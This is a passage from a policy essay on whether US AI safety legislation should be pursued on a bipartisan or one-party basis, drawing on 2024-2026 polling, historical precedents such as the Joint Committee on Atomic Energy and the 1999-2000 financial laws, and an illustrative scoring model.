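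The two patterns can also combine. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues argue that on issues where the parties regularly disagree, voters respond to which party is in power rather than following policy closely. Support for the liberal side tends to rise under Republican presidents and fall under Democratic ones. If AI became such an issue, Democrats would have the most public support for safety law while Trump could veto it, and would start to lose some of that support in 2029 if they won the presidency.

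### What ownership rests on

Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* examines why voters trust one party more on an issue. Egan finds that the party that owns an issue does not consistently have more popular policies or get better results when it governs. Republicans, for example, have not reliably reduced crime more than Democrats have. Voters seem to reward the extra money and legislation that a party gives its own issues when it is in power.

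Parties also follow public opinion less closely on the issues they own, so if Democrats owned AI safety, they might pass a stricter law than most voters wanted. That would make a thermostatic reaction more likely. But the same tendency could help the law survive the reaction, because Democrats would be less likely to abandon it after a few bad polls.

### Has a gap opened on AI?

The finding that 91% of Americans want guardrails comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. Of those adults, 74% called guardrails very important and 17% called them somewhat important. A majority that large must include most Republicans. If Republicans were 30% of the sample and all of the other 9% of respondents were Republicans, 70% of Republicans would still have wanted guardrails.

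Other polls allow a direct comparison of the parties. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) includes a 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favors regulation, and the Miami Herald reports a later one. Common Dreams covers a 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes both followed the September debate.

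| Date | Pollster and sample | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AIPI, voters | Competition with China does not justify racing ahead without rules | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Reported December 2025 | Demand Progress, 2,257 likely voters | Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AIPI, 1,007 likely voters | Support a "formal review process" for AI models | 76% | 64% | 12 |
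| 18–21 September 2026 | Economist/YouGov, adults | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap's apparent growth, from nothing to more than 20 points in about two years, could be due entirely to changes in the question. Each row asks something different, and the two largest gaps are about how worried people are, while the smaller ones are about policy or companies. The AP-NORC poll found the parties far apart on one question but close together on another that it put to the same people. When it asked what the government's priorities should be, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and the shares were similar in both parties.

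The 22-point gap in worry between Democrats and Republicans in AP-NORC (2026) is well outside the margin of error. That margin is 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, or about 6 points for the difference between them. It is less clear when the gap opened. Quinnipiac's figure for people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September, but an average can stay steady while the two parties move in opposite directions, as happened on climate.

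The best-known survey taken since the election does not settle the matter either. For *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*, Shepard, Daniller and Van Green (2026) asked 10,247 adults in mid-November whether Trump or congressional Democrats would have the better approach to six issues, none of which was AI.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a different pattern in earlier surveys, from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were consistently less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but the parties were closer in what they expected AI to do. Support for regulation rose in 2023, and a majority of the Republicans came to favor regulation. The gap may therefore have been narrowing, and it evidently does not have to grow every time AI gets more attention.

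Many voters do not yet associate AI with a party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. Among all adults in that poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% Republicans. An NBC News poll in late February and early March found a similar near-tie, at 19% and 20%, according to ArcaMax. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September, gives Democrats a significant advantage, so which party has the edge on AI is as unsettled as the other polls on trust suggested.

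A clear cue could therefore still have a large effect. If Trump campaigned against a "formal review process" and moved Republicans by the 15 points that Barber and Pope found, their support would fall from 64% to 49%. If he endorsed it, their support might rise to 79%. Other Republicans could also endorse restrictions on AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) quotes Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster who thinks Democrats are making "a big strategic error" by not owning the issue. He worries that Vice President JD Vance could back a moratorium on data centers before most Democratic presidential contenders do. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had already backed a one-year moratorium. Data centers are a separate issue from catastrophic risk, but these examples make it more plausible that some Republican leaders would want to restrain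 the industry.

### Guardrails, a slowdown or a pause

Support falls as the proposed measures become stricter, but it remains high for most measures short of a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favored making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

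Yet in a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, according to Common Dreams. The pause would last until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The difference between 68% and 30% is probably due mostly to the answers each poll offered. People who would be content with a slowdown can support a pause when the only other choice is to oppose it. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group and four-fifths of its "slow down" group supported a pause, the total would be about 68%.

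The word "guardrails" also covers competing policies. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House includes outside safety assessments, so a voter who wants guardrails may think Trump has already provided them. People also have different dangers in mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. The first group might be satisfied with rules about biological weapons and hacking, even if those rules did nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

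Voters also want to stay ahead of China, which could conflict with safety. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% in the same poll thought staying ahead was important, while 81% put safety ahead of innovation. The poll included no question on whether safety or staying ahead of China mattered more.

### An experiment with trade-offs

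Researchers can study such priorities further with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

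Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. That preference is clear but far below 91%, because people were also weighing the proposals' other features. Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. They also preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

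Across the seven countries, whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to these preferences. How risky and unpredictable they thought AI was mattered more. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics, but it does not show that Republicans and Democrats would agree on a bill. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled people from countries as different as China and Brazil, none of the three settings involved frontier models escaping control, and the proposals had no sponsors. A direct test of one-party ownership would show everyone the same testing law and tell them, at random, that Trump, a leading Democrat or both supported it.

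### Why agreement among voters may not reach Congress

Legislators worry about the voters who might punish them, and those voters can be a small part of the public. Suppose a senator faces 1,000 Republican primary voters, of whom 640 favor a formal review process and 250 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters would abandon the senator for voting no, the senator would lose about 13 of them. If 10% of the opponents would do so over a yes vote, the senator would lose 25. The senator is safer voting no, although supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one. Apart from the 64% support, these figures are invented, but AI does seem to be a low priority for most voters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. In Quinnipiac's survey of registered voters, 71% preferred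 candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but that preference may not decide how they vote.

Republican voters disagreed with their party's leaders in 2025 over the attempt to bar state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that Republicans opposed the ban by 50% to 31% in a poll of 1,022 voters. The organization was campaigning against the ban, so the poll's wording may have favored that result. House Republicans passed the ban despite this opposition, and the Senate then removed it almost unanimously. Republican voters' opinions are unlikely to have changed much in those few weeks, so something else must explain most of the difference between the two chambers.

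Legislators may also misjudge what their voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans most of all. A Republican legislator might similarly assume that his voters share Trump's view of guardrails. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, blames money instead. According to Newsweek, he told his followers that technology executives help write their own regulations and fund politicians, and that he doubts Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

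Legislators who read the polls correctly would still find that their voters' other priorities differ by party. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. Republican and Democratic legislators could therefore disagree about how many months of delay a safety test is worth, even while faithfully representing their voters.

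Voters' attitudes to compromise may be another obstacle, more so among Democrats than Republicans. Shepard and colleagues report that in November, 53% of Republicans wanted Trump to try to work with Democratic leaders, up from 37% in January. But 72% of Democrats wanted their leaders to stand up to Trump on issues important to Democratic voters, even if that made it harder to address critical problems. A Democratic senator who negotiated an AI law that Trump would sign might therefore have more trouble defending it to their voters than a Republican who voted for it.

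## Can agreement between the parties produce weak or mistaken law?

Yes, and Congress has passed such laws by very large majorities. In 1999 and 2000 both parties voted to loosen the rules on banks and to leave a huge market in financial contracts almost unregulated, a few years before the crisis of 2008. From 1946 to 1977 a bipartisan committee controlled nuclear policy in Congress and came to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee. Several Democrats now want a similar committee for AI.

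### What agreement can cost

If a bill needs everyone's consent, the person who wants the least decides how strong it can be. Suppose five people must accept an AI bill: the two Senate party leaders, the chair and senior minority member of the committee, and the president. If each has an independent 80% chance of accepting mandatory testing, all five will accept it about 33% of the time. If making the tests optional raises each person's chance to 95%, all five will accept the bill about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sponsor who badly wants a law would settle for optional testing, which was in the Thune–Klobuchar draft.

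The parties can also agree to do nothing, as the Senate did in its unanimous 1997 vote on climate treaties. On AI, leaders of both parties might conclude that any binding rule would give China the lead. Legislators worried about AI safety would then have no party to take up their case.

Agreement also removes the people with the best reason to look for mistakes. An opposition party gains by finding and publicizing a bill's faults, although it also exaggerates and invents them, as with the claim that the Affordable Care Act would create "death panels." When both parties want a bill to pass, only a few dissenters are left to check it, and their colleagues can ignore them. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act passed with a surtax that every legislator could see and that later led to the Act's repeal.

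### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In an interview published on 7 December 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also proposed a committee with members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Slotkin (2026) wants it to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry".

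Congress created the original committee in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency that controlled both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It had 18 members, nine from each chamber. Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains the unusual powers that made it one of the strongest committees in the history of Congress:

- It handled every bill on atomic energy. No other permanent joint committee in modern times could write legislation.
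- It sent identical bills to the House and the Senate. If the chambers passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise.
- The agency had to keep it "fully and currently informed". From 1954 the Defense Department had to do the same on atomic matters.
- From 1951 the agency had to bring certain decisions to the committee before acting, such as sharing secret data with another country. The committee then had 30 days to try to stop them.

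Secrecy made the joint committee even stronger. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

Observers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with most of the progress in civilian nuclear power. When its members were united, Congress almost always followed them, even against the president.

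The committee's members were united partly because they all wanted more nuclear power. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a hostile history by the journalist Kennedy Maize, recounts that members angry with the agency usually thought it was moving too slowly. James Ramey, the committee's top staff member, later became one of the agency's commissioners. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee three times, later lobbied for General Electric, which built reactors. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee gave the rest of Congress one bill rather than several to choose from, and it settled many important questions privately with the agency.

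The committee did catch some dangers. In 1956 the agency let a company start building a reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own safety advisers, and kept their report secret. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, objected, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring the agency to publish such reports. But the law also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

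By the early 1970s, critics were complaining that the same agency promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and began giving parts of the committee's work to other committees. Both chambers voted in August 1977 to abolish the committee, and the law is dated 20 September (U.S. Congress, 1977). Both parties had protected nuclear policy for three decades, and public doubts about safety had taken years to receive proper attention.

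### Would the model suit AI?

A new committee would lack some of the old one's advantages. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decisions without passing a law. Most legislators in the 1950s knew little about atomic energy and deferred to the committee, whereas many now have their own AI bills. The old committee got its information from a government agency. Private companies hold most of what an AI committee would want to know, so the committee would need subpoenas or a law requiring companies to disclose it.

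The atomic committee's rules allowed a party no more than five of the nine members from each chamber, and a bill needed the votes of ten of the 18. Under the same rules in 2027, Democrats could have ten seats and approve a bill without Republicans if all ten voted for it. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. If each party controlled one chamber after a later election, each would have nine seats and could block the other. The atomic committee never had to work in a divided Congress.

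The members' shared goal matters more than their powers. Slotkin wants limits on AI, but party leaders might appoint people who agree mainly on beating China, and the committee would then push companies to go faster. One safeguard would be to let other committees keep writing rival bills. The select committee that Sen. Hickenlooper's office described in November would work alongside the existing committees in this way. Chris Van Hollen's plan, as Giella reports it, also combined a joint committee with more oversight by the existing ones. A joint committee has supporters outside Congress too, including the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, whose *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* is concerned with AI systems that automate AI research.

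### The financial laws of 1999 and 2000

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 kept ordinary banks apart from firms that trade in stocks and bonds, until the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999 let them merge. A year later, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act dealt with *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan.

| Date | Measure | Chamber | Vote |
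|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 1999 | Banking bill, first version | Senate | 54–44 |
| 1 July 1999 | Banking bill, first version | House | 343–86 |
| 4 November 1999 | Banking bill, final version | Senate | 90–8 |
| 4 November 1999 | Banking bill, final version | House | 362–57 |
| 19 October 2000 | Derivatives bill, first version | House | 377–4 |
| 15 December 2000 | Spending package that included the derivatives law | House | 292–60 |
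| 15 December 2000 | Spending package that included the derivatives law | Senate | No recorded vote |

Only one Democrat voted for the banking bill when it first passed the Senate. Over the following months, Democrats won changes on customers' privacy and on lending in poor neighborhoods, and most then voted yes. Their opposition improved parts of the bill, but the parties did not fight much over its main purpose. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, says in the Congressional Record's *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999* (1999) that members and administrations of both parties had been trying to pass such a law for his whole career. American Banker's *Senate Passes Reform Bill Gramm Calls for a Sequel* compares the final vote to "a city council approving a new stoplight". John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, warned that banks would become "too big to fail" and that taxpayers would have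 to rescue them, but few of his colleagues listened.

Even the regulators mostly agreed on derivatives. Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked in 1998 whether contracts that large firms traded privately needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission all opposed her, and Congress barred her agency for six months from writing new rules. The 2000 law then put most of these contracts outside the agency's authority. It also preempted state gambling laws that could have applied to them, without putting a comparable federal standard in their place.

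People still disagree about how much the two laws contributed to the 2008 crisis. The insurer AIG had used derivatives to promise payment if mortgage investments failed, without setting aside enough money, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. In 2011 the official inquiry's six Democratic appointees called the derivatives law a key turning point on the way to the crisis, and its four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the dissenters put more weight on cheap credit and a housing bubble, and noted that European countries with different rules had similar trouble. The fourth mainly blamed the American government's housing policy.

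The case against the banking law is weak. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed without ever having merged with ordinary banks, and Washington Mutual failed because of bad mortgages that Glass–Steagall would have allowed. The law may even have helped in 2008, by making it easier for healthy banks to buy failing securities firms. The case against the derivatives law is stronger, because better rules might have forced AIG to hold more money against its promises. But even without the law, the regulators who had opposed Born would probably have left the market alone. The derivatives law seems to have made the crisis worse but not to have caused it.

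The Dodd–Frank Act, which nearly all Republicans opposed, brought most of the derivatives market under regulation in 2010. A law passed almost on party lines therefore corrected a mistake that 377 House members had voted for, though only after a crisis.

### Passing laws while few people are watching

Congressional leaders had put the derivatives law into a huge year-end spending package, where few voters could have noticed it. In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Slow Boring, 2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argue that a lack of attention helps bipartisan laws pass. They say members of the minority party don't want to give the president a famous victory, but nobody loses a primary over a law voters have never heard of. Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, tougher rules on shell companies and $35 billion for clean energy research.

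Bazelon and Yglesias advise campaigners to brief congressional staff, recruit members with varied politics and avoid making a bill look like one party's win. Damon Linker adds in *The Secret Congress paradox* (The Week) that pundits and activists who loudly demand a bill may ensure that the other party rejects it.

It is hard to tell whether obscurity helps a bill pass or whether easy bills are too dull to attract attention. One of the article's main examples is a 2021 bill on water pipes. A commenter on Slow Boring objected that the bill got little coverage because it provided no money. Its contents became law that November as part of President Biden's infrastructure act, one of the most heavily publicized bills of the year. Nineteen Republican senators voted for that act even though Biden had campaigned hard for it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that obscurity helps.

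The second test is election law. Bazelon and Yglesias thought a deal on it would probably fail because no issue was more prominent. Eighteen months later, Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act as part of a spending package, and Yglesias (2022) named it the week's obvious good news in *Beginning to feel a lot like Mailbag*. The act left out voting rights, so perhaps prominence matters less than whether voting yes looks like a defeat for a legislator's own side.

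By that standard, AI safety has become harder since the 2026 campaign. President Trump has publicly rejected the need for guardrails, and Slotkin told Time, "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Attention has driven the parties apart, but public alarm also helped produce the rare bipartisan moment on AI that Solender described in September. No law followed.

Congress could probably still pass some narrow measures quietly, such as a permanent legal basis for the federal testing center, security standards for model weights, or a common format for incident reports. It could put them in the annual defense bill, which usually passes with votes from both parties. A power to block releases could not pass quietly, because the companies' lobbyists would notice it even if voters might not. When few voters are watching a bill, the people still following it tend to have money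 at stake, and they have more influence over the details.

### When a deal is worth making

Bargaining between the parties can also make a law better, as it did with the Atomic Energy Act. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have given the military strong influence over atomic energy. A House committee rushed to approve it. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator, and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, got the Senate to set up a special committee instead, which held months of hearings. Truman withdrew his support for the first bill, partly because it would have made the new agency's leaders too hard for him to remove, and Congress chose civilian control. Cooperation helped because it gave Congress more time and a rival bill, two things the joint committee later seldom offered.

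Another reply is that Congress can strengthen a modest law later. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mostly paid for research and helped the states, and Congress added national air standards in 1970. An AI law that only required companies to report incidents could likewise produce the evidence for a stronger one. Seven years is a long time in AI, though, and the argument fails if the first law stops the states from acting in the meantime.

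Agreement between the parties may matter most for rules that depend on other countries. According to Newsweek, Dario Amodei of Anthropic would be open to a verifiable pause on advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks such a pause is unlikely. Chinese leaders would want some assurance that the next American president would keep the bargain. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel their nuclear agreement with Barack Obama, and Donald Trump left it three years later.

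A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it can't pass without support from both parties unless one party holds about two-thirds of the seats. Support from both parties does not make a treaty permanent. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union banning medium-range missiles, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. But the treaty had lasted 31 years, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

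## When would one-party ownership be the better route for AI safety?

One-party ownership would probably be the better route if the worst danger comes after 2030, the party wins enough power to pass a strong law, and that law lasts about five years. If dangerous models arrive sooner, a modest bipartisan law would do more good. Writers on AI safety disagree about which future to plan for, and some doubt that advocates can much influence whether a party adopts their cause.

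### What writers on AI safety advise

Dean Ball advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan advised Biden's. In a joint op-ed summarized by AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked left and right not to fight over catastrophic risk, because it threatens national security whoever governs. They proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, argues that there may also be too little time for a party fight. Its author, who has campaigned on emissions and inequality, thinks fighting governments and corporations at the same time is slow at best.

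The usual argument for one-party ownership is that politicians find it easy to put off a cause neither party owns, whereas a party that cares about an issue keeps working on it even when it is out of power in Washington, as Democrats did on AI in California and New York.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that regulation is political and objects only to commitments that AI safety doesn't need. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid but also posts constantly about zoning, so that people start to wonder whether the asteroid is real. The essay therefore argues that safety organizations should take no position on other issues, their public figures should keep their other opinions private, and the movement should cultivate champions on both left and right.

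One reader objected in the comments that keeping away from the left had already done harm. The reader argued that safety-minded people had joined AI companies and helped them race, and that allies on the left would have made them warier of the profit motive. Someone replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so rejects the idea that it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Neutrality is also hard for a movement whose members mostly share one outlook. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports a 2024 survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend. Fewer than 2% called themselves conservative. Judd Rosenblatt, whose company AE Studio works on alignment, thinks most effective altruists cannot see the world as a Republican does. He suggests they ask whether Democrats would support AI safety if it also meant banning gay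 marriage. Keeping quiet about other causes might help a little, but Merkley and Stecula linked climate skepticism to party leaders' messages, which safety organizations cannot control.

### Will the issue become partisan anyway?

Rosenblatt says that things tend to become partisan. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, explains how this could happen. Most voters will know that AI matters without seeing clearly what it does, so politicians will attach it to fights they already have. Sanders fits it into his campaign against corporations and Hawley into his against big technology companies. Support for an AI bill then depends much more on how people feel about prices or jobs than on whether its tests would work.

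Leicht thinks that frontier safety needs precise rules and that a crude rule could push companies to use their strongest models internally, where the public has less influence over them. He would keep the subject out of campaigns for as long as possible and use the threat of a populist backlash to make companies negotiate. He admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives may try to find a solution first, which voters can then judge.

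It may be too late for agreement between party leaders. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. In 2024, by contrast, 12 House members from each party had agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. The sorting was subjective, and the journalist moved a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after hearing from their offices. A member can also like AI and still want mandatory testing, and none of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation.

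Two studies of voters give some reason to doubt that a party split is inevitable. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages changed people's policy preferences but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that partisan use of AI will depend on whom the public thinks it helps and hurts. Politicians may therefore find catastrophic risk harder to exploit than job losses, since a catastrophe would hurt supporters of both parties.

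In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written early in 2026, Leicht predicted a short opportunity for legislation after the midterms. He expected it to close around late 2027, when the presidential primaries got going, because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it. He also expected President Trump to sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance. Trump's signature looks less likely now. In September, after the heads of the major AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the threat of a veto because it gives Congress a reason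 to choose light rules.

### Which party, and on what terms?

Some writers who would work closely with one side choose the Republicans. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional around the time of Trump's return to power, argued that Republicans were far better placed to take major AI risks seriously. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* recommended a deal with the "tech right", the technology investors and officials close to Trump. Safety advocates would accept federal preemption in return for rules on frontier models. Leicht feared that the populists most likely to replace the tech right understood the technology less well. His argument depends on the tech right wanting a deal, and he conceded that some of them saw no need for one.

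In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Seth Herd (2026) would support a candidate worried about AI from either party. He expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters have to choose between sincere and insincere candidates in the primaries. A president could then slow development without waiting for Congress. A commenter doubted that AI would decide many primary votes, and Herd agreed that few voters care enough yet.

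Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act suggests that a bill with sponsors from both parties can improve when one party is strong. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says the original bill once seemed the best anyone could hope for in a Republican Congress. With Democratic majorities coming, she is rewriting it to put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and to make developers report near misses. The new version would also let the government order a developer to fix or pause a model if the developer had not done enough to prevent a catastrophe. The stronger bill still needs Republican votes, and the power to pause models will make those votes harder to get.

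### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained much of the politics of regulation by asking who bears the costs of a policy and who gets the benefits. *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, describes four combinations:

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics, as with Social Security | Client politics, as with farm subsidies |
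| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics, as with pollution limits | Interest-group politics, as with labor law |

AI safety law is what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, since everyone would benefit a little and a few companies would bear the costs. Wilson thought such laws usually needed an entrepreneur who could alarm the public and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. General Motors had him investigated after he attacked its cars, and the scandal embarrassed the company. In 1966, Congress passed a federal car safety law with no recorded votes against it.

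A party can also play this role, with more staff and for longer than a single campaigner could. But an entrepreneur can sometimes win over both parties, as happened with the car safety law. Some AI executives have done part of the work by warning about their own products.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms meant to benefit the general public after Congress passes them and attention moves on. He finds that they last when they change the institutions that produced the old policy and lead companies to invest in the new one. In 1978 Congress deregulated airlines and arranged to abolish the board that had set their fares. Airlines rebuilt their routes around the new rules, and soon there was no agency to restore the old system and little industry support for doing so. In 1986 Congress lowered tax rates and closed many tax breaks, but the same committees kept the power to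 grant new ones, and much of the reform was gradually undone. Both laws had bipartisan support, so something else must explain why one lasted better than the other.

Congress protected deregulation by closing an agency, an advantage AI safety lacks because an AI safety law depends on an agency that keeps operating. Companies' investments in adapting to the new rules could still help protect such a law.

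### How close are the precedents?

These ratings are rough judgments from the three histories:

| Feature | Affordable Care Act | Wagner Act | Climate policy | AI safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible beneficiaries | Many | Many | Few, except for subsidies | Almost none |
| Organized supporters | Strong, including hospitals | Strong unions | Strong groups, weaker in Republican states | Well funded, with few members |
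| Concentrated industry opposition | Divided | Strong | Strong | Divided |
| Need for an active regulator | Moderate | High | High for limits, low for tax credits | Very high |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Very fast |

The Affordable Care Act is the weakest of these precedents for AI safety, though advocates of a party-line law often cite it. Insurance subsidies reach people without officials having to judge a new danger every few months. Emissions limits are a closer match, because their benefits are hard to see and they depend on an agency that a president can direct to weaken them. These features would also make a bipartisan AI law fragile, so they are a stronger argument against relying on any single statute than against one-party ownership.

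AI safety has an advantage over climate policy because its industry is divided. Leading the Future, a political spending group that opposes AI regulation, raised more than $100 million from donors including the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group took in no new donations in the quarter before the election, while groups favoring safety rules became a major source of campaign money.

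Those groups are trying to influence both parties. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to build Republican support for safeguards. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the progressive group Guardrails Action promised "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety rules.

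Money cannot fully replace members, though. In a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Unions could tell a senator how many of their members lived in the state. AI safety donors can threaten to fund advertisements, but they would have to keep funding them for years after a law passed.

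### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula can combine the four yardsticks of passage, strength, durability and time:

expected protection = chance of passage × strength × years in force

Strength runs from 0, for a law that does nothing, to 1, for a law as protective as any Congress could write. The dates determine how many years count. All the inputs below are illustrations, not estimates:

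| | Bipartisan law | Party-line law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Strength | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Starts in | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lasts | Beyond 2040 | 7 years |
| Score through 2030 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Score through 2036 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Score through 2040 | 1.30 | 1.96 |

Through 2030, the bipartisan law would be in force for three years and score 0.30 (0.25 × 0.4 × 3), while the party-line law would be in force for one year and score 0.28. After that the party-line law scores higher, because each year it is in force adds 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the bipartisan law. Through 2040, it would break even with the bipartisan law if it lasted about 4.6 years. The Wagner Act went 12 years without major changes, but some of the 2022 clean energy credits lasted only three, so seven years is possible but far from certain.

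The result depends heavily on the 35% chance of passage. If Democrats have a 50% chance of winning the presidency and both chambers in 2028, and a 30% chance of then getting a strong law past the filibuster, the chance of passage falls to 15%, and seven years in force are worth only 0.84. The law would have to last almost 11 years, nearly the whole period from 2030 to 2040, to match the bipartisan one. Advocates of the party-line route therefore need a plan for getting a law past the filibuster as much as a plan for winning the election.

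Adding up years also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, so a law that takes effect too late to cover the first dangerous model can still score well.

### What the model leaves out

Advocates could try both routes in turn, seeking a bipartisan law in 2027 and, if that failed, a party-line law in 2029. With the original numbers, the first attempt would add 1.30 and the second three-quarters of 1.96, for a total of about 2.77. That total already accounts for the risk that a weak bipartisan law would prevent a stronger one later.

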